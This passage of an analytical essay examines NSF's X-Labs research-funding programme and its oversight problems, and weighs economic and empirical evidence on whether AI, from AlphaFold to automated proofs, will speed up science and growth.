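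The link to the White House is looser. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published the White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a plan for reforming American research. He recommends X-Labs by name, as well as "curiosity-driven institutes", which are close to Watney's X01, and regranting, which is close to X03. He also wants a metascience unit in each science agency and "golden tickets" that let a single reviewer rescue an ambitious proposal. In his cover letter he warns that institutions built for the last century will slow down even the most capable AI models, which is Watney's central argument. IFP had answered the White House's request for science policy ideas, but many others had made similar recommendations, so the resemblance doesn't show that Watney was the source.

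NSF has already acted on one of these ideas. In October 2026 it said it would set up an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research and to publish the results. It had not yet advertised for someone to lead the office.

### Whether X-Labs take money from universities

The new programme arrived at a bad time for American science. In 2025 the White House ordered NSF to cut its budget by more than half, though Congress later restored much of the money. NSF has also been short of leaders since its director resigned in April 2025, and the administration dismissed all 22 members of its board a year later. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The $5 billion for AI will come out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies.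 Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. The newsletter that published Zhang's report says that senators, unlike the House, have proposed modest increases for NSF ahead of a deadline on 11 December.

Many scientists therefore suspect that X-Labs will be paid for with money from their grants. Mervis found in June 2026 that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20 to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3%. By mid-June it had made an eighth as many new grants as a year earlier. Mervis's unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, and NSF declined to comment. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World that X-Labs was a "terrible idea" and accused the administration of moving as much money as possible out of basic research.

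Correa replies that the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created for such experiments, and that the programme takes only about 2% of NSF's budget. The arithmetic partly supports this, since an average of $150 million a year is 1.9% of the $8.1 billion Congress approved for NSF's research directorates. Mervis mentions rumours that NSF was holding back $1 billion or more. X-Labs could account for only a small part of that, unless NSF was setting aside several years of funding at once. Basic research has been cut, but most of the cuts probably have another cause.

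Watney answers that X-Labs should complement ordinary grants, not replace them. In *NSF Tech Labs* he also thought the politics were favourable, because Republicans wanted to fund research outside universities and Democrats wanted NSF to spend the money promised in the CHIPS and Science Act. He expected the programme to avoid some of the worst arguments about universities' overhead costs. But he underestimated the problem, because he had proposed paying for the labs from existing budgets, and launching them without a new law provides no extra money. Unless Congress adds some, funding X-Labs will leave less for other things, and university scientists are right to ask what will be cut.

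### Accountability, judging success and training

The features that make X-Labs flexible also make them harder to supervise. OTA frees them from many of the usual rules, a few reviewers decide who gets very large sums, and Watney wants "minimal reporting overhead". The economist Pierre Azoulay, whose research found benefits in funding people instead of projects, wrote a sceptical essay in Science about X-Labs. He accepts that grants are bureaucratic and too conservative, but argues that block-funded institutes can also become rigid and concentrate power and patronage in a few hands. A scientist whose grant application fails can apply elsewhere, but one who falls out with the head of an institute may have to leave.

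The danger is greater if politicians choose what gets funded. The administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, decide which research gets federal money. As a remedy, Correa proposes light but public reporting on what each lab received and produced. Watney acknowledged the difficulty to Zhang, saying that NSF would have to oversee teams while "giving them space to do their thing". His proposed cap on renewals would help a little, since no group of labs could keep all its money permanently, but NSF has not announced such a cap.

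It will also be hard to tell whether the labs have worked. Watney told Zhang that "it's not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail", and he expected NSF to compare the labs with ordinary grants. But NSF will pick the teams it thinks most promising, so they might do better than other scientists under any system. Half a dozen labs in different fields are also too few for a statistical comparison to show much. It would be fairer to compare the winners with teams that complete the nine-month trial but don't get the larger award, though those teams would differ from the winners too. And the value of some of the best research, such as Karikó's, takes longer than a lab's term to become clear. X02 labs are the easiest to judge, because NSF can check at the end whether they have produced a dataset or an instrument, which may be one reason it started with them.

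The last objection is about training. University grants pay for graduate students as well as results, which Azoulay counts among the old system's strengths. X-Labs would rely on permanent staff instead. At 1% of the budget, this would hardly affect the supply of new scientists, and the labs would give some of them good jobs. It would matter more if Congress expanded the programme tenfold, as Watney hopes it might, because the labs would then hire many more university-trained scientists while receiving some of the money that used to pay for training.

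## Where others disagree and what the evidence shows

### Decades of research in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to compress decades of research into years. He imagines "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, made up of millions of AI agents that can carry out projects for their owners, like very able employees. Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom, explains why this could happen in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), though he doubts it will happen quickly. In his scenario, AI agents that write most code help build better AI, which then supplies billions of research assistants running a hundred times faster than people. These assistants invent better chips, robots and medicines, and the robots take over physical work.

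The strength of this argument is that it removes the limit in Jones's models from the 1990s, the supply of human researchers.

Watney agrees that AI can multiply what scientists produce, but he gives no date and puts more weight on institutions. Judging from his essays, he would probably reply to Amodei that even geniuses need data, equipment and money, which the present system distributes slowly.

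### The weak-links model

Growth economists mostly expect something slower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of many separate tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even with infinite output of every other task, the remaining task limits how much the economy can produce, which is what Jones and Tonetti mean by a weak link. They set σ at 0.3.

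Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people at doing it. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the gain comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across US private business. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the TFP growth since then would have been lost.

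They also work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to three shares. Some of the figures are from the paper, and we calculated the rest.

| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
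| One third (all cognitive work) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If σ is 0.3, unlimited thinking at no cost would make the economy only about a fifth larger, but if σ is 0.75, the economy would more than triple. So the sceptical result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured very precisely.

These are one-off gains. In the full model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation, and growth accelerates. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this fast case, the model's incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from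 May 2026 show a newer run in which growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

The historical half of this rests on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each period, and they themselves call this a "heroic measurement." If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to 0.1 points.

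Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects to what the model leaves out. It has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity on every task, whereas Coey argues that real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them up. The model also has no way for AI to improve AI in particular, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow faster than the population. Coey admits that suggesting these extensions is much easier than building them.

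The most optimistic reply accepts the model but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be comforting confused dementia patients and rewiring old buildings for several decades. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that AI will do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires, because general-purpose robots will arrive around then. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Most of the gap between 2.5% and 30% depends on when robots can do ordinary physical work, which is more a question of engineering than of economics.

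Watney used the same reasoning in 2020, when he said a driverless taxi saves little if somebody still has to sit at the wheel. He appears to see slow grants as a weak link in research, and the earlier calculation about paperwork shows how such a link holds research back more as AI improves. But fixing one link helps only until another becomes the bottleneck, and his proposals cover only the links inside science.

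### Rules and deployment

The economist Eli Dourado goes through the economy industry by industry in his 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* and argues that the next bottlenecks are mostly political. Local land-use rules determine what housing costs, and estate agents still took nearly 6% of most American sale prices decades after the internet should have undercut them. Building a solar farm, a power line or a mine takes years of permits and lawsuits. The Biden administration opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. Dourado is certain that AI will transform the media, where nobody needs a permit, but he puts that industry at perhaps 2% of world GDP. He thinks that unless politics changes, the Great Stagnation will continue however good the models get.

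Watney made a similar point to Beckworth about the Hoover Dam and the offshore wind farm near New York. But Dourado's list shows a gap in Watney's later argument. Even if an X-Lab designed a much better geothermal well, the company that wanted to drill it would still need the same permits.

Dourado goes too far when he says that no amount of AI would make a difference. He covers only four industries, as he admits, and he gives examples of digital tools that already help with drilling and turbine design. He also says that replacing an operation with a pill clearly raises productivity, and Watney wants AI to find such pills.

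### More papers and less progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor most directly challenge the idea that AI multiplies scientific output. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they collect, progress has been flat or slowing. For instance, Matt Clancy found that 90% of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

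Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that publishing so many papers itself helps slow scientific progress. Scientists can read only so much, so they rely on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. AI makes papers easier to produce, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

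AI also adds mistakes. They had already found errors from the misuse of machine learning in over 600 papers across 30 fields. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. Accurate predictions can also keep a wrong theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits.

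Watney shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis. Like them, he blames citation counts and tenure for timid research and doubts that ideas are inevitably getting harder to find. His proposed X-Labs would employ permanent engineers, which fits their complaint that scientists write bad software. He would presumably add that these engineers wouldn't need a long list of papers to keep their jobs, though this is an inference. But when he cites GNoME's 2.2 million proposed crystals as evidence of what AI can do, he is counting production, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

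Their evidence also has problems. They acknowledge that one of their measures, which uses citations to identify "disruptive" papers, doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. Looking at what happened after scientists started using AlphaFold is more useful.

### Whether a strong model speeds up a field

The best study so far is Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). In July 2021, Google DeepMind gave researchers free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. About 8% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's database already had a structure from experiments, so the predictions added little for those proteins but were new for the rest. Hill and Stein compared research on the two groups, about 547,000 proteins in total, from 2017 to 2024.

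Before the release, the numbers of papers on the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the rest, and the increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. These papers dealt with questions such as what a protein does or how it contributes to disease, not with determining its structure. Papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that AlphaFold caused the shift.

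This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but not that they discovered more in total. Suppose the two groups of proteins started with equal numbers of papers, as their averages roughly imply. Moving fewer than one in twenty of all the papers from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones could then produce a relative rise of 20%, with no increase in the total. This calculation is not Hill and Stein's.

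Structural biologists, whose work AlphaFold might have replaced, kept depositing experimental structures at almost the same rate after its release. Over 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so the biologists weren't just finishing old projects. Predictions can't fully replace these experiments, because about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold places "very confidently" are in the wrong position, and a protein often changes shape when a drug binds to it.

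Instead, biologists used the predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, it helps to start from the known structure of a similar protein. Among teams that reported a starting structure for a protein with no close relative, more than half were using one from AlphaFold by the end of the study.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report a result more favorable to AI in *AI in Science*. They found that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49% more structures than other structural biologists, but warn that these researchers may have been more innovative or better funded to begin with. That probably explains much of the difference, since the total number of structures submitted barely changed. Their estimates for papers are much smaller, at 5% more for laboratories and 2.5% more for individuals.

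Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, but their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep much of this work secret. Hill and Stein think biologists may first have to find out what the proteins do, in which case drug research could follow later.

GNoME has a weaker record. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined its published structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Another group, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, reanalysed the results of the robotic laboratory at Berkeley and concluded that it hadn't made any new materials and that its software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. GNoME's 380,000 predicted stable structures could still be useful as a list of things to try, but they can't all be counted as discoveries.

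Watney's claim would look much stronger if drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures increased over the next few years without falling elsewhere. If that drug research didn't increase even after basic research had caught up, AlphaFold would be an excellent tool that changed what the field studied without speeding it up much.

### Funding, or laboratories and patients

Watney treats funding as the main constraint on AI-driven science. Mathematics and computer science show how fast research can move when results are easy to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's Aletheia system solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week in a February 2026 contest, the best result of any entrant. Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language called Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

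In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its models had found the core of the company's own refutation without human input. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

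Private companies produced the refutations without X-Labs or any reform of federal grants, so funding institutions don't seem to be the main limit in fields where a computer can check answers. The refutations are much weaker evidence about biology, where nobody can check an answer by reading it.

Google DeepMind's own examples show the difference. The microbiologist José Penadés had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, Google's Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation, which he hadn't published, first among five. That would have saved his team years of searching, but they would still have had to test it in the laboratory. Co-Scientist also chose three existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and two worked in human liver cells, while neither of the two chosen by a Stanford expert did. The sample is tiny and the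 company is describing its own product. Even so, the company concludes that ideas have become easy to generate but remain slow to test.

Clinical trials are slower still. Amodei has suggested that better drugs could shorten them to about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. About 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. AI may well raise that figure, but doctors still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

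Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Scientists can test drugs for it on a type of rat that predicts human results unusually well, so almost 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% for diseases in general. But good predictions haven't been enough to attract many companies, and only two drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

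Regulators could shorten this by accepting bone density as a substitute for fractures, but getting that measure approved took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than the science. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them, and people in the industry told her that this gets trials started about twice as fast as in the United States.

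Money can speed up some experiments. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, an AI drug company that gained speed by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. An X-Lab could buy all of that, and few ordinary grants would pay for it. This evidence helps Watney's case the most. But a block grant can't make fractures happen sooner or change what regulators accept as proof.

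A fair test would give laboratories the same AI models and compare those with flexible long-term funding to those on standard grants. If the labs with flexible funding confirmed results much faster, Watney would be right about funding. If both groups spent most of their time waiting for cells, patients and regulators, trial reform should come before new research institutions, at least in medicine.

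### Whether discoveries become growth

Even confirmed discoveries may not raise growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, reports a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues that covers over four decades of data on American firms. The researchers found that firms get at least as many ideas for each dollar of research as they used to, and that each idea adds about as much to a firm's growth as before. But a general trend that drags down all firms, whether or not they innovate, has worsened.

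This contradicts Bloom and his colleagues, who found that keeping computer chips improving at the old pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. The two studies measure different things, though. Fort's team relies partly on patents, and a firm can file more patents without making more progress, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. If Fort's team is right, more ideas alone won't end the slowdown. EIG suggests looking at the slow spread of ideas from the best firms to the rest, an ageing population, and large companies that use political connections to keep out rivals. It still says better science funding is necessary.

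Forecasts of AI's effect differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite two. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. TFP has recently grown by 1.0% a year, so AI would raise growth to at most 1.1% on Acemoglu's estimate and 1.7% on Aghion and Bunel's, compared with just over 2% in the post-war decades. Watney's 2020 claim of 20 to 40% improvements would roughly imply a gain of 0.5 to 1 point, a range that includes Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Both forecasts are two years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

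So far the American economy looks more like the slow case of the weak-links model. In the fast case, income per person is already growing by 4.2% a year when the simulation starts, and by over 6% a year by 2030. US labour productivity rose by only 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Productivity isn't quite the same measure as income per person, but the gap is large.

Steady growth wouldn't prove that AI had failed, either. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, summarises an article in which Jones shows that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Growth might have slowed without them, and AI may be the next invention that keeps it at 2%. Better health could also be worth more to people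 than what it adds to GDP.

National figures alone therefore can't show whether Watney is right. Comparing industries would tell us more. If AI-driven science matters for growth, productivity should speed up first in the industries that depend most on new research, such as drugs, batteries and materials, and the firms that adopt the discoveries should pull ahead. If laboratories produced many more confirmed discoveries but productivity in those industries still hadn't risen after about ten years, Dourado and EIG would have the better explanation.
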